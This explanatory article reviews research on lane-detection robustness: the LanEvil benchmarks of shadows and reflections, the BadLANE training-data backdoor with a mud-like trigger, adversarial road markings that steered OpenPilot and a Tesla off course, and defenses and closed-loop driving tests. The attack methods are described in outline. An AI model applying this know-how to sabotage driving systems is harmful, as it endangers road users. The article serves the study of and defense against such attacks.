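# Aishan Liu's research on the robustness of lane detection: LanEvil and BadLANE

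## What is lane detection, and how can it fail?

Lane detection means finding lane lines or road edges in a car's camera images. Aishan Liu, an associate professor at Beihang University in Beijing, co-authored two papers in 2024 on how it fails. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that natural patterns such as shadows, reflections and tire marks lowered the share of correctly placed lane points by an average of 5.37 percentage points across five common models. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2024) introduced BadLANE, an attack that alters a tenth of a model's training images to plant a hidden fault that mud-like marks later trigger.

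LanEvil and BadLANE both appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference. Tianyuan Zhang is the first author of LanEvil, and Liu is the sixth of eight. Xinwei Zhang is the first author of BadLANE, and Liu is the second of five and the corresponding author. Liu also claims that role for LanEvil on a personal web page, *Selected Publications*. An extended version, LanEvil++, followed in July 2026 under the title *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It added tests of driving vision-language models, which take camera frames and text and answer questions about driving or issue driving commands. Aishan Liu is the third of its nine authors, and the corresponding author is Xianglong Liu, one of Aishan Liu's two doctoral supervisors.

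Liu had worked on AI failures in physical settings for years before turning to roads. Liu's publications include work on adversarial patches (small patterns that make an image model misread a scene) in 2019, attacks on automatic checkouts in 2020, camouflage in 2021, and objects that mislead X-ray baggage screening in 2023. A good part of the more recent work is on backdoors, the kind of hidden fault that BadLANE plants, including a 2025 paper on robots and other agents that a language model controls.

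### From camera image to steering

Carmakers use lane detection mainly for lane centering, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical system into three steps. First, a lane detection model finds the lane lines in the part of the camera frame that shows the road. Then a controller plots a path midway between the left and right lines and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the car turns its wheels at a limited rate. The system that Sato and colleagues tested can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

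Because of that limit, one bad frame at 45 mph (72 km/h) can push the car only about 0.3 millimeters sideways before the next frame arrives. Errors become dangerous when they last. They can also compound. If the model places the lane too far to the right, the car steers right, and the next frame shows road further to the right. A fence shadow that stays in view for several seconds is therefore a greater concern than a single garbled image.

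According to the survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the controller also has to receive each lane line separately, as an ordered list of points or as a curve, because it must calculate the center line between them. Many models find the lines in the flat image, and a later step projects them onto the ground as if the ground were level. On a hill, the car can therefore get the wrong lane position even when the model has detected the lines correctly.

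LanEvil sorts lane detection models into five families and tests one model from each. Segmentation models, such as SCNN, classify each pixel by whether it lies on a lane line. Keypoint models, such as GANet, find points and group them into lines. Anchor models, such as LaneATT, start from a fixed set of candidate lines and predict how far the real line lies to the side of each one. Row-wise models, such as UFLD, pick the cell in each row of the image that is most likely to contain the line. Curve-fitting models, such as BezierLaneNet, output the few numbers that define a curve.

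Other papers group the models differently. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) lists four families and leaves out keypoints, while *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) treats row-wise models as a kind of anchor model. The differences between families matter in practice because each gains speed or accuracy by making some assumption about what lanes look like. A segmentation model assumes little but has to classify many background pixels. Row-wise and anchor models assume that lane lines run roughly along the direction of travel and do not bend much, which makes them fast. UFLD can process more than 300 images per second, against 75 for one segmentation model of similar accuracy. Curve fitting needs so little computation that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, could run it on a device much like a smartphone. But Sato and Chen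 note that this family is biased toward straight lines, since most lanes in the training data are straight. This bias is a problem because the shadow of a fence or a power line is often long and straight too.

### How researchers score a lane detector

The two standard scores, Accuracy and F1-score, come from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, a contest on highway images. TuSimple's labels describe each lane as a series of points, one for every 10 pixels of image height. Accuracy is the share of these true points that the model places within 20 pixels of their correct position:

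Accuracy = correctly placed points ÷ all true points

The F1-score deals in whole lanes. A lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. Precision is then the share of the model's predicted lanes that match a real lane, and recall is the share of real lanes that the model finds. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

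If a lane has 50 points and the model gets 44 of them right (88%), the lane counts as found. If it gets only 42 right (84%), the lane counts as missed. In an image with four such lanes and 44 correct points on each, Accuracy is 88% and the F1-score is 100%. If a shadow makes the model get two more points wrong on one lane, Accuracy falls to 87% (174 points out of 200). But only three of the four predicted lanes now match, and the model has found only three of the four real ones, so precision, recall and F1-score all fall to 75%. If the shadow causes two more errors on every lane, Accuracy is still 84%, but the F1-score is zero.

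This cutoff is probably a large part of why the models in LanEvil lost twice as much F1-score as Accuracy, 10.70 points against 5.37. It also means that once fewer than 85% of a lane's points are correct, further errors don't lower the F1-score, so a lane with 42 correct points counts the same as a lane with none.

Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified either the 20-pixel or the 85% threshold. A car can hold the center of its lane despite an error of more than 20 pixels, as long as the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. Points close to the car matter more for steering than distant ones, yet Accuracy weighs all points equally. It also weighs all lanes equally. Missing the far line of the neighboring lane doesn't affect lane centering, but if a model misses the left line of the car's own lane, the controller may mistake the neighboring lane's line for it and drift left.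 Both mistakes can lower Accuracy by the same amount. A drop in either score is therefore evidence that a model has become less reliable, but only weak evidence about where the car will go.

### Three causes of failure

Some failures come from natural, local patterns that hide lane lines or resemble them. LanEvil calls these patterns environmental illusions. Sunlight through a roadside railing can cast bright stripes on the asphalt that look much like paint, and a road repair can leave a long straight seam. Earlier robustness tests in computer vision mostly applied snow, blur or noise to the entire image, whereas an environmental illusion can alter only the region where the model has to find lane lines.

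An attacker can also study a finished model and design a pattern to mislead it, which researchers call an adversarial attack. Two papers brought this to wide attention in 2021. In one, presented at USENIX Security, Sato and colleagues used patches that looked like dirty road repairs to attack OpenPilot's lane centering in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. The attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took about 0.9 seconds on average, well under the 2.5 seconds an average driver needs to react to a hazard. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. A real car also hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. In those trials, the team fed recorded attack data into the car instead of laying a patch on the road.

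In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), including researchers from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, tested real markings on a real car. They placed small markings at a crossroads, and a Tesla Model S in auto-steer mode followed the resulting fake lane 5.1 meters sideways into the oncoming lane. They blamed an overly sensitive model, which accepted faint marks that a driver would hardly notice. Tesla confirmed the behavior, replied that drivers should pay full attention while auto-steer is on, and mentioned no plan for a fix. The car ran software from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about Teslas on the road today.

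The crossroads is a weak point of the experiment. In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, Sato and Chen point out that lane centering generally isn't meant for intersections without lane lines. They ran their own tests on simulated highway drives and counted an attack as successful if it moved the car more than 0.735 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds. Drawing a line on the road succeeded in 95% of scenarios against LaneATT, 93% against UFLD, 70% against SCNN and 48% against PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting model. PolyLaneNet was the hardest to fool, yet it had the lowest Accuracy of the four on TuSimple's ordinary images. The simulation was rough, though. Even with no attack, the car strayed more than 0.735 meters from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of the runs, depending on the model.

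An attack that fools a model does not necessarily affect the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection did not affect a full driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments like those of Sato and Jing, which traced the error's effect on steering.

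An accidental pattern can also look the same as a deliberate one. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists sun shadows among the means that attackers have used against lane detection, along with patches, stickers, traffic cones and projected lines. The same shadow can be an accident or an attack, but the risk has to be estimated differently. For accidental shadows, engineers can estimate how often they occur on real roads. An average over ordinary roads doesn't measure the risk of an attack, because the attacker picks the place, the time and the model.

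The remaining cause is tampered training data. A lane detection model learns from images with the correct lane lines marked on them. Someone who can alter some of those images can pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with false lane lines, and the model then learns that false association along with the correct ones. Researchers call the tampering data poisoning and the resulting fault a backdoor. Han and colleagues built the first physical backdoor for lane detection in 2022, with traffic cones as the trigger. BadLANE is a backdoor attack meant to keep working when the viewpoint or weather changes. Zhang and colleagues chose mud as its trigger partly because lane detectors were already known to perform poorly on dirty roads. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) has since developed the idea further.

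A backdoor is harder to find than the other two kinds of weakness, because the model scores about as well as one without a backdoor until the trigger appears. High accuracy on clean roads would not rule out a backdoor, nor would a good result on LanEvil's shadows and reflections, unless those images happened to contain the trigger.

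## How much do shadows, reflections and road damage degrade lane detection?

To measure how much a shadow degrades lane detection, researchers need two pictures of the same road, one with the shadow and one without, but collections of real photographs seldom contain such pairs. CULane, a dataset of more than 130,000 road images, has a category for dazzling light. The detector in *DiffusionLane* (2025) reached an F1-score of about 75% on that category, against about 81% on the whole dataset. But the dazzling-light images show different roads and traffic, so glare may explain only part of the gap.

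For LanEvil, Zhang and colleagues got around this by building their roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They treat a scene as a combination of fixed objects S (the road, fences), moving objects X (cars, pedestrians) and conditions C (weather, light). The simulator then renders, through a function R, what a car's camera would capture:

image = R(⟨S, X⟩, C)

LanEvil creates an environmental illusion by changing one of these factors and rendering the drive again. Tire marks alter S, a cyclist alters X, and a low sun that casts a fence's shadow across the road alters C. Since the rest of the scene stays the same, the drop in a model's score measures the effect of that one change.

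The benchmark has 14 types of illusion in four categories:

| Category | Types | Clean test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Traffic obstruction | pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shadow | streetlights, fences, railings, overhead wires | 2,051 | 6,441 |
| Reflection | sunlight, streetlights, other vehicles | 4,600 | 17,000 |

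The lit strip between the shadows of two overhead wires can look like a lane line, and streetlights reflected on wet roads are white or yellow, the usual colors of lane markings. Traffic causes a different problem by hiding the lines, as when a van covers one. The five severity levels differ in factors such as lighting, the amount of traffic and how much of the road an object hides.

The test set covers 94 editable scenes across nine types of road and 12 kinds of weather. Each drive supplies 50 to 300 consecutive frames, so many of the 50,292 test images look nearly alike, and the number of scenes better indicates how varied the test is. The 40,000 training images contain none of the designed illusions, so the results describe models that had not been trained on them. A carmaker that trained its model on many images with shadows might see smaller drops in accuracy.

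In LanEvil++, Zhang and colleagues support their choice of categories with crash records from the United States and Britain, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. This evidence is reasonable, but they offered it two years after choosing the categories. Most drivers in such records are also human, and the patterns that confuse them may not mislead a lane detector.

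### Results for the first five models

Zhang and colleagues trained one model from each of the five families on the clean images and then tested it on both halves of the test set. All figures are percentages, and the drops are in percentage points:

| Model | Clean Accuracy | Accuracy drop, all illusions | Accuracy drop, shadow | Accuracy drop, reflection | Clean F1 | F1 drop, all illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
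| GANet | 88.08 | 7.53 | 9.58 | 10.02 | 83.25 | 14.61 |
| LaneATT | 78.85 | 5.32 | 6.59 | 7.59 | 53.80 | 10.85 |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.52 | 5.52 | 9.54 | 5.87 | 47.95 | 8.46 |
| UFLD | 69.90 | 4.44 | 6.27 | 6.42 | 31.65 | 8.08 |
| SCNN | 69.36 | 4.05 | 4.95 | 4.16 | 49.19 | 11.49 |

GANet scored highest on clean images and also lost the most Accuracy, while SCNN had the lowest clean Accuracy and lost the least. SCNN's smaller loss does not make it the safer choice, because GANet's Accuracy with illusions was still 80.55%, higher than that of any of the other four models on clean images. SCNN misplaces three in ten lane points even without illusions, so it has fewer correct points to lose. Its loss was also small only in Accuracy, as its F1-score fell by 11.49 points, the largest drop after GANet's.

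The harm rises steeply with severity. The models lost an average of 2.61 points of Accuracy and 7.06 of F1-score at level 1, and 19.12 and 34.10 at level 5. The overall average losses, 5.37 and 10.70, are much closer to the level-1 figures. If the drop grows with each level, level-5 images can make up at most about 13% of the altered images, because a larger share would push the average F1 drop above 10.70. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect milder illusions, and a model could do far worse in severe glare or heavy shadow.

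The averages also depend on how many images each category has. Reflection accounts for 47% of the altered images and road damage only 7%. Weighting the four categories equally reduces the average drops to about 4.9 points of Accuracy and 9.0 points of F1-score, as calculated from the paper's table. The benchmark does not measure how often drivers meet each pattern, so neither weighting reflects it.

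### Are shadows the worst?

Zhang and colleagues single out shadows as the greatest risk because they caused the largest average Accuracy drop, 7.39 points. The other averages, calculated from the same table, make it a closer contest:

| Category | Mean Accuracy drop | Mean F1 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.39 | 12.42 |
| Reflection | 6.81 | 12.82 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.88 | 6.85 |
| Road damage | 2.49 | 3.78 |

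Reflections reduce the F1-score slightly more than shadows do. They also cause the larger Accuracy drop in three of the five models (GANet, LaneATT and UFLD). Shadows cause the larger drop in mean Accuracy only because of BezierLaneNet, which lost 9.54 points to shadows and 5.87 to reflections. Without that model, the mean drop would be 7.05 points for reflections and 6.85 for shadows. BezierLaneNet may have lost more to shadows because curve-fitting models are biased toward straight lines, but SCNN, which fits no curves, also lost more to shadows.

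The ranking also depends on how severe the designers made each pattern. There is no common scale for comparing a level-3 crack with a level-3 shadow, so wider cracks or fainter shadows could have changed the order. The safest reading is that, in this benchmark, shadows and reflections do about equal harm, and clearly more than road damage or traffic.

### Two more detectors, and illusions in pairs

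LanEvil++ keeps the same images and adds two detectors, LaneFormer and CLRNet. Both date from 2022, the same year as GANet, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as recent. Across all seven models, Accuracy falls by an average of 5.27 points and F1-score by 10.49, almost the same as for the original five. Reflection now reduces Accuracy more than shadow does in five of the seven models, but shadow still causes a slightly larger average drop, 7.20 points compared with 6.95.

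LaneFormer reached 89.98% Accuracy on clean images and CLRNet 88.21%, so both appear to beat GANet's 88.08%, although the paper's text still calls GANet the best. But the averages for LaneFormer and CLRNet, which were added later, weight the four categories equally, while those for the original five models give more weight to categories with more images. With equal weights, GANet's clean Accuracy is 89.08%, and only LaneFormer beats it. LaneFormer also lost less Accuracy to illusions, 5.29 points against 6.96 for GANet on the same basis, so high accuracy on clean roads doesn't have to come with a large loss on altered ones.

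Real roads often combine illusions, such as a crack that runs through a shadow. Zhang and colleagues tested GANet on all six pairings of the four illusion categories, with 100 images per pairing. Accuracy dropped by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 7.5 for single illusions, and they conclude that a second illusion makes detection moderately worse.

The individual pairings only partly support that conclusion. GANet lost 8.6 points with road damage and traffic obstruction together, roughly the sum of its losses with each alone (4.01 and 4.22). But it lost 9.2 points with shadow and reflection together, less than with either alone in the main test (9.58 and 10.02). Adding reflections to a shadow is unlikely to help a lane detector, so the difference probably comes from the choice of scenes. A fairer test would apply each illusion to the same scenes, separately and then together.

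### Vision-language models

LanEvil++ also tests four driving vision-language models: DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. Zhang and colleagues cut their simulated drives into 1,596 clips of six frames each, 465 clean and 1,131 altered. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers about each clip, and experts corrected them. The questions cover the scene, its objects and lanes, how things are moving and what the car should do. The paper gives the number of question-answer pairs as 41,855 in one place and 48,155 in another, probably because someone swapped two digits.

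The models lost an average of 2.03 points on the GPT score, the main measure. The average loss rose from 1.34 points at severity 1 to 9.11 at severity 5. Traffic obstruction lowered the score most and shadow least, by 0.56 points, a very different order from that for lane detectors. Zhang and colleagues give the drop for traffic obstruction as 3.51 points, but the four results in their table average 3.26.

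The figures 2.03 and 5.27 measure different things, so they can't show whether these models cope better with illusions than lane detectors do. *DriveLM* (2023), which introduced the model of that name, explains that ChatGPT produces the GPT score by rating from 0 to 100 how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The score measures no distances on the road, whereas accuracy depends on where the model places each lane point. A model could place a lane line well to the left of where it is and still answer correctly that the car should go straight on.

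A model can score well without seeing the road. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave 12 vision-language models driving questions with the images blacked out. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of the score it got with clear images. DriveLM's score for planning questions fell only from 68.71 to 65.24, though its score for predicting what other road users would do fell from 44.33 to 4.70. Dolphins scored higher without images on all four kinds of task. Dolphins also had the smallest drop of the four models in LanEvil++, 1.39 points, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most robust. The results with blacked-out images suggest that its drop may have been small because it makes little use of the images.

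The design of the questions may also explain why traffic obstruction had the worst results. Each clean clip and its altered version have the same questions and answers. A shadow doesn't change the right answers, but a pedestrian who steps into an empty road can change what the car should do. If the shared answer describes the empty road, a model that correctly reports the pedestrian loses points. The experts who checked the questions may have removed such cases, but Zhang and colleagues don't report checking for them.

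It is also unclear what data the vision-language models were trained on. Zhang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the models on LanEvil++, but also that LanEvil++ contains only test material for such models. If the models were trained on some of the clips used to test them, their scores would be too high and the drops hard to interpret.

### Training models to ignore false lanes

In the original LanEvil paper, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defense, Attention Area Mixing (AAM). The idea is to find the patterns that mislead a model and add them to its training images. It works in five steps:

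1. Find the hard examples, the images on which the model's Accuracy or F1-score is below the dataset's average.
2. For each one, calculate which parts of the image most influence the model's error, and draw the result as a heat map.
3. Blur the map, keep the areas above a threshold and discard the small ones. This leaves the regions on which the model relies most.
4. Compare these regions with the true lanes. Where they overlap too little, the model is relying on something other than a lane line, so cut out a rectangle around that region and store it.
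5. Blend a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image, using the true lanes to decide where it goes, and train the model on the result.

The labels still mark only the real lanes, so training penalizes the model when it follows a pasted pattern.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAM on LaneATT and UFLD. It raised Accuracy under illusions by an average of 3.76 points, compared with 1.24 for other methods, such as blanking out part of an image, shifting its colors or blending two images. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors, lowered Accuracy by 1.45 points, so resistance to such changes evidently doesn't carry over to large, visible shadows.

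Adversarial examples may still be useful as part of a broader defense. *A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration* (2026), also from Beihang University, combines them with a filter for the input image and extra training weight for difficult scenes. It reports 27.3% better detection accuracy on CULane than undefended models. The strategy was also meant to stop deliberate attacks, so its gain isn't comparable with AAM's.

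Illusions had lowered the scores of LaneATT and UFLD by an average of 4.88 points. AAM's gain of 3.76 points would recover about three quarters of that, provided the models performed as well as before on clean images. But Zhang and colleagues don't report clean-image scores from before and after adding AAM or its 2026 successor. AAM could have made the models worse on ordinary roads. It could also have improved them everywhere, in which case the gap between clean and shadowed roads might hardly have narrowed.

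In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add snow, rain, fog, dusk or darkness to ordinary road photographs, keeping the lanes in place so that the original labels still applied. They then trained CLRNet on either 24,000 ordinary images or 24,000 images spread across ordinary conditions and the five generated ones. The mixed set raised the F1-score from 51.79% to 84.88% in snow and from 87.28% to 91.64% on ordinary images, so some of the benefit was general improvement. The gain in snow probably overstates the benefit in a real snowstorm, because the same generator produced both the training and the test images.

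The Multimodal Illusion Defense Approach (MIDA), the 2026 successor to AAM, has one part for images and one for text. The image part, AAM++, cuts out regions that received little of the model's attention as well as the misleading ones. It pastes the low-attention regions where attention is normally high, and the misleading regions where it is normally low. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 4.23 points for LaneATT and UFLD, about half a point more than with AAM.

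The text part, PAT++, searches for a string of words to put before each question to a vision-language model. On hard examples, the search favors strings that make the model respond that it will focus on the factors affecting the road. On ordinary examples, it favors strings that preserve the correct answer. The full method raised the GPT scores of DriveLM and Dolphins by an average of 3.82 points, compared with 1.93 for other defenses.

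That gain is about twice the average of 1.89 points that the two models had lost to the illusions. With the defense, they scored higher on altered roads than they had on clean roads without it, so the defense must do more than cancel the effect of the illusions. It may help the models understand driving scenes in general, or it may produce answers worded more like the ones ChatGPT compares them with. MIDA also gave the best scores under snow, blur and other changes that affect the whole image, which fits a general improvement but doesn't rule out a change in wording. Testing the defended models on the clean clips would show how much of the gain is specific to illusions.

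## Do the detection errors make a vehicle drive wrongly?

A misplaced lane line is dangerous only if it changes where the car goes. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with closed-loop tests, in which a system's outputs steer a simulated or real vehicle, so each error affects what the camera records next. The original LanEvil paper tests OpenPilot and Apollo, a self-driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. LanEvil++ adds LMDrive, a driving vision-language model, and two small robot cars on a tabletop track.

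| System | Test | With illusions | Without illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | 8 simulated cases, 5 drives each | Strayed in 92.31% of frames (road damage only) | No figure given |
| Apollo | 8 simulated cases | Stopped in 6 of 8 | No figure given |
| LMDrive | 8 simulated cases, 5 drives each | Strayed in 77.5% | Strayed in 11.25% |
| JetBot | 4 track routes, 10 runs each | Completed 9 of 40 runs | Completed 32 of 40 runs |
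| LIMO | 4 track routes, 10 runs each | Completed 4 of 40 runs | Completed 23 of 40 runs |

"Strayed" means that the vehicle moved more than 0.285 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds. The deviation rate is how often this happened.

### Three simulated systems

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot on two cases from each illusion category, starting a simulated Audi 5 to 10 meters before the illusion with a speed limit of 45 mph. The deviation rate rose in all four categories as the drive went on. In the tire-mark case, the car hit a wall.

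The 92.31% figure is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. It comes from only two road-damage cases, or ten drives, and the frames within a drive are not independent, because once a car begins to drift, many of the next frames are likely to count as failures too. Neither paper's main text gives a rate for the same roads without damage. Simulated cars can stray with nothing to mislead them, and some did in Sato and Chen's workshop tests, even though the limit there was much looser. If OpenPilot strayed in half of all frames on clean roads, the damage would explain less than half of the 92.31%. The collision is better evidence because Zhang and colleagues show it beside a drive on the same road without tire marks.

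LMDrive's rate of straying was 77.5%, far above its 11.25% baseline on clean roads. It is unclear how Zhang and colleagues counted, though. With 40 drives, 77.5% is 31 drives, but 11.25% would be four and a half, so they either counted something other than whole drives or made more drives on clean roads. Some of the straying may also have been sensible. If two of the eight cases put traffic in the way, as in the OpenPilot test, the car could easily have moved more than 0.285 meters sideways to avoid a cyclist. Even if it swerved deliberately in all ten drives from those two cases, it would still have strayed in 21 of the other 30.

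Apollo stops when it meets a lane line, so Zhang and colleagues used a different measure for it, the number of stops. A needless stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, but it is a different failure from leaving the lane and isn't always serious. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ended that investigation because it had found little demonstrated hazard, but those cars slowed down unexpectedly, which is milder than stopping. It is also unclear how many of Apollo's six stops the illusions caused, because there is no count of its stops on clean roads.

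### Why image scores predict driving poorly

Road damage lowered the Accuracy of the five lane detectors by only 2.49 points on average, the least of any category, yet in simulated drives OpenPilot strayed in 92.31% of frames on damaged roads. A small loss of Accuracy therefore does not guarantee a small effect on steering. These results don't show that road damage is the worst category for driving, because the main text gives no OpenPilot rates for the other three. OpenPilot also runs its own model, which was not one of the five detectors.

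The two measures can disagree. If a model places both lines of the car's lane 15 pixels too far right, every point is within the 20-pixel limit, so Accuracy is 100%, but the path midway between the lines also shifts right. If it instead places the left line 25 pixels too far left and the right line 25 pixels too far right, Accuracy is zero, but the midpoint is correct. A long tire mark could plausibly cause the first kind of error, a small shift in one direction that lasts for many frames.

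Sato and Chen measured how well Accuracy predicts steering on 100 recorded highway scenarios. They ran each lane detector through a series of frames, simulated the steering that followed and recorded how far the car ended up from the center of its lane. For detectors given some extra training on similar roads, higher Accuracy went with a smaller sideways error on ordinary drives, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.65 depending on the detector. When the road had patches designed to mislead the detector, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant.

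On ordinary roads, a model with higher accuracy also may not drive better. SCNN, the segmentation model, scored 89% on TuSimple, and PolyLaneNet, the curve-fitting model, scored 72%. But they did almost equally well in simulated driving, with PolyLaneNet slightly ahead.

Measuring errors in meters on the ground instead of pixels helps only a little. Under attack, the average correlation between that measure and the car's sideways error was 0.29. Distant points dominate the measure because they have the largest errors, although they matter least for steering. Sato and Chen's alternative simulates the steering that would follow from a single frame. Its average correlation with the sideways error was 0.95 under attack and 0.59 on ordinary drives. The correlation under attack is so high partly because the measure uses the same simulated controller as the full test.

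Natural illusions probably fall somewhere between these two conditions, because shadows and the like are not designed to steer a car off the road. Zhang and colleagues could test this by applying a steering-based measure to LanEvil, whose scenes are already editable simulated drives.

### Real photographs, robot cars and one real car

To check the simulated results against real roads, Zhang and colleagues mounted a camera on a vehicle and drove the same highways and city streets repeatedly, at different times and in different weather. They picked 1,400 frames that covered all 14 illusion types, matched them with normal frames of corresponding scenes and marked the lanes by hand. They then tested a version of LaneATT trained on TuSimple. Its losses were much larger than those of the LaneATT model in the simulated benchmark:

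| Category | Accuracy drop, simulated images | Accuracy drop, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.43 | 7.48 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.66 | 8.61 |
| Shadow | 6.59 | 13.55 |
| Reflection | 7.59 | 12.84 |

This is good evidence that the illusions also cause errors outside the simulator, but weaker evidence that real illusions do two or three times as much harm as simulated ones. People who pick frames by hand tend to choose clear examples, while the simulated averages mostly reflect mild ones. The two detectors also differed in size and training data, and TuSimple contains only highways, so unfamiliar city streets may have made some illusions harder to handle.

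The track tests came closer to driving. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four LanEvil routes on a tabletop, cast shadows with adjustable lamps and imitated road damage with textured patches. JetBot, a two-wheeled robot with a camera, used LaneATT. LIMO, a four-wheeled robot, used the vision-language model Dolphins with the language model LLaMA. A run counted as completed if the robot reached the end without a collision.

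JetBot's fall from 32 completed runs to 9 and LIMO's from 23 to 4 are too large to be due to chance. But these robots steer far more crudely than cars. JetBot decides every half second whether to drive straight or turn, and it drives straight only if the detected lane center lies in the middle fifth of the image. One bad frame can therefore cause a wrong turn that lasts half a second, whereas OpenPilot receives new lane positions 20 times a second and can change the steering only slightly each time. LIMO also drove poorly with no illusion present, failing 17 of its 40 runs. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for shadows and road damage separately.

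Zhang and colleagues also drove a real car with its driver assistance on through a shadow resembling those in LanEvil, and they report that its steering deviated noticeably. The car was an unreleased model and a confidentiality agreement covers the test, so they give no distances, speeds or number of attempts. The evidence is therefore anecdotal for now, though it concerns the kind of vehicle that matters most.

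### How close is the simulator to reality?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their simulated images differ little from real ones. A hundred people rated LanEvil's images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.98 for real photographs. But an image that looks natural to people may still affect a lane detector differently from a photograph. A more direct test is to train a detector on one kind of image and try it on the other. Zhang and colleagues did this with LaneATT and three sets of real images (all figures are F1-scores in percent):

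| Real dataset | Trained and tested on real images | Trained on LanEvil, tested on real images | Trained on real images, tested on LanEvil |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 48.34 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 55.98 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 58.26 |

On real roads, the detectors trained on LanEvil scored only 4.6 to 7.4 points lower than those trained on the real images, and extra training on just 100 real images cut the gap to between 1.2 and 2.7 points. LanEvil's ordinary roads evidently resemble real ones closely enough to be useful for training. But these scores are weak evidence of whether a simulated shadow misleads a detector in the same way as a real one, and the 1,400 photographs are better evidence of that.

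In the other direction, much of the fall from 96.77% to 48.34% probably has nothing to do with simulation, because LanEvil is hard even for detectors trained on it. In the main benchmark, a smaller version of LaneATT trained on LanEvil scored only about 46% across clean and altered images together, slightly worse than the larger version trained on TuSimple.

The 48.34% score also combines the effects of unfamiliar scenery and illusions, because the LanEvil test set contains clean and altered images and Zhang and colleagues give one score for the whole set. Further training on LanEvil's clean images raised the score to 62.92%. Those images contain no designed illusions, so most of the 14.58-point gain probably came from adapting to the simulator's roads and lane markings. Separate scores for clean and altered images would show how much of the remaining error comes from the illusions.

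Zhang and colleagues also found that, on matching frames, LaneATT's Accuracy was 71.1% in the simulator and 69.6% in the physical test. The physical test used the tabletop track, so this shows that the track resembles the simulator but doesn't show that either resembles a road.

### Do current cars still depend on lane lines?

According to Sato and Chen, OpenPilot's model in 2022 produced a left lane line, a right lane line and a suggested driving path. The controller aimed for the average of that path and the midpoint between the lines. Unlike the lane detectors in their study, the model also used information from earlier frames. Zhang and colleagues don't name the version they tested, so it is unclear how much false lane lines contributed to the 92.31%. A newer version might give the lines less weight and still follow a tire mark, since the suggested path comes from the same camera images.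 In that case, LanEvil's scores for lane detectors would be a poorer guide to how OpenPilot drives.

Other sensors can help, though none simply replaces the camera. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes what each contributes. Lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, so a shadow should not change its readings. Radar works well in fog and rain, but it captures much less detail and can detect little of the paint on flat asphalt. A car that combines sensors can compare their readings, but the software that resolves conflicts between them can also fail.

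A car can use a stored map to work out where the lanes should be even when glare hides them, if the map is current and the car's position is known precisely. Such maps are expensive to maintain, so companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted systems that build a map while driving. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* tested two of these map-building models on 100 scenes where one side of the road diverges, such as forks. Without interference, one model drew the road as symmetrical in 31 scenes and the other in 60. Both models work from camera images, so they provide no independent check on camera errors.

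Evidence from production hardware is scarce. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. Three publicly available object detectors detected the car with more than 90% confidence while the lights were off, but their confidence repeatedly fell below 40% with the lights on. This test did not cover Tesla's own detection software or lane detection. NHTSA told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to such lights.

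### The US investigation of Tesla

The closest official evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires supervision by the driver. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in March 2026. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this stage typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The latest official step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2. News coverage up to early December shows neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

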